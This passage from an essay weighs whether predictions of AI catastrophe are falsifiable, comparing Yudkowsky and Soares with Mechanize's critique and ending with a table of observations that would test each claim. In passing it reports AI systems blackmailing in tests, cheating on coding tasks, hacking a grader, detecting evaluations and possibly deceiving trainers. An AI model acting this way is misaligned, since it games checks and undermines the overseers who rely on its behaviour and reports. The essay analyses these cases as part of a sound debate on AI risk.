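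Merton doubted that education alone could break such a circle. To break it, people had to give up the original belief, and he thought they rarely did so just because someone told them the truth.

A prediction can also lead people to act in ways that make it false, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons was partly of this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares want their warning to work the same way. If governments respond by banning superintelligence, nobody will find out whether it would have killed everyone, and critics can say the ban was unnecessary.

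### The charge that predictions of doom can't be tested

Some critics think Yudkowsky and Soares have made an untestable claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to their book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on behalf of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the MIRI researcher of the same surname.) The three argue that a theory of how AI systems acquire their goals is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about the systems that precede superintelligence. They don't demand proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists.

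Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings biscuits to the office of poisoning them, and that such suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

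The biscuit example shows that a merely possible motive isn't enough to justify an accusation. But we trust colleagues' biscuits partly because we know from experience how rarely people poison one another, and we have no such experience of superintelligent machines.

The Mechanize essay also contains an argument that weakens its main charge. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as evidence that AI systems develop "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are recognisably human failings, and that the evidence therefore points to "human drives". If they are right, the theory of alien drives made a prediction that fared badly, so they can't also claim that no evidence bears on it.

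S.K. disputes that reading of the evidence in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply. S.K. mentions GPT-4o's fascination with spirals, which some Claude models share and which is hard to describe as a human drive. S.K. also argues that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with dangerous goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should expect weak systems to behave well. For example, if a dangerous model behaved well 95% of the time and a safe one 99%, seeing good behaviour would lower a 50% probability of danger only to 49%.

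Tests are also less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. S.K. thinks the best current models probably can, and OpenAI's Astra reportedly could about half the time.

Replying to a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a more capable model might find it too, even if no current model can. The reader added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as contrived. This is a good defence of using theory to identify a danger, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the danger is nearly certain, because a long chain of plausible steps can contain a weak one.

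The pessimists do not deserve special credit for every prediction that came true. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Engineers therefore knew decades ago that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards, and both sides expected this to continue. The agents' attempt in the summer of 2026 to hack the program that was grading them fits both theories.

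The two sides make different predictions about what happens when companies correct bad behaviour in AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers must solve alignment before any system is powerful enough to kill everyone, because they won't get a second try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. During that period, they argue, engineers can find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

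If the optimists are right, serious incidents should become rarer as companies learn from them, even as models gain ability and freedom. If the pessimists are right, fixes that work on one model should often fail on the next, or make the bad behaviour harder to see. Outside evaluators could start recording incidents and the results of fixes now. These records would be far more useful than a count of friendly conversations, though they wouldn't prove that a fix would work on a superintelligence.

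Readers of the Mechanize essay also discussed betting on the question. An ordinary bet on doom is useless to the pessimist, who can't collect after a catastrophe. They considered having the optimist pay $1,000 now and the pessimist return $2,000, adjusted for growth in world share prices, at the end of 2034 if life is still normal. The pessimist gains on average if the chance of a catastrophe, or of changes so great that money no longer matters, is above 50%. Such a bet can show how confident someone is, but not who is right before the deadline. The optimist in the discussion also saw a 25% chance that ordinary reasons would keep him from getting his money back.

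The charge is partly right, because nobody can test a claim about superintelligence directly without building one. That makes extreme confidence, such as Yampolskiy's 99.99%, hard to justify, though the danger could still be real. The same difficulty applies to Mechanize's belief that repeated testing and repair will keep working, since nobody has tried this on a system that could overpower its makers.

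### Which observations would come in time

Some evidence would settle the dispute only after it was too late to act. Kokotajlo warns that people could lose their influence years before the usual milestones, such as the release of a superhuman AGI or a doubling of the world economy in four years. Doubling that quickly would require growth of about 19% a year. A government that waited for such growth might no longer be able to change the outcome.

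In the table, "predicted" means the claim implies the observation, and "ruled out" means the observation would refute the claim. "Open" means the claim is compatible with the observation but doesn't imply it. The table uses the version of the inevitability claim with a 2035 deadline.

| Observation | Inevitability | Unstoppable race | Locked-in doom | In time to be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
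| A verified joint halt lasts a year | Open | Ruled out | Open | Yes |
| A rival rejects a serious offer of an inspected halt on equal terms | Open | Predicted | Open | Yes |
| Countries sign a halt, and inspectors catch one of them racing | Open | Predicted | Open | Yes, if they catch it early |
| Another year of racing, with no serious attempt to stop | Open | Predicted | Open | Yes, but it reveals little |
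| Safety fixes keep working as models become more capable | Open | Open | Open, but less likely | Yes |
| Somebody secretly builds AGI during an inspected ban | Predicted | Predicted | Open | Too late to prevent AGI, perhaps not superintelligence |
| An inspected ban lasts until 2060, and nobody builds AGI | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open, but much less likely | Too late for decisions in the 2020s |
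| People live safely alongside superintelligence for a century | Open | Open | Ruled out | Too late |
| AI systems take control permanently and kill most people | Open | Open | Predicted | Too late |
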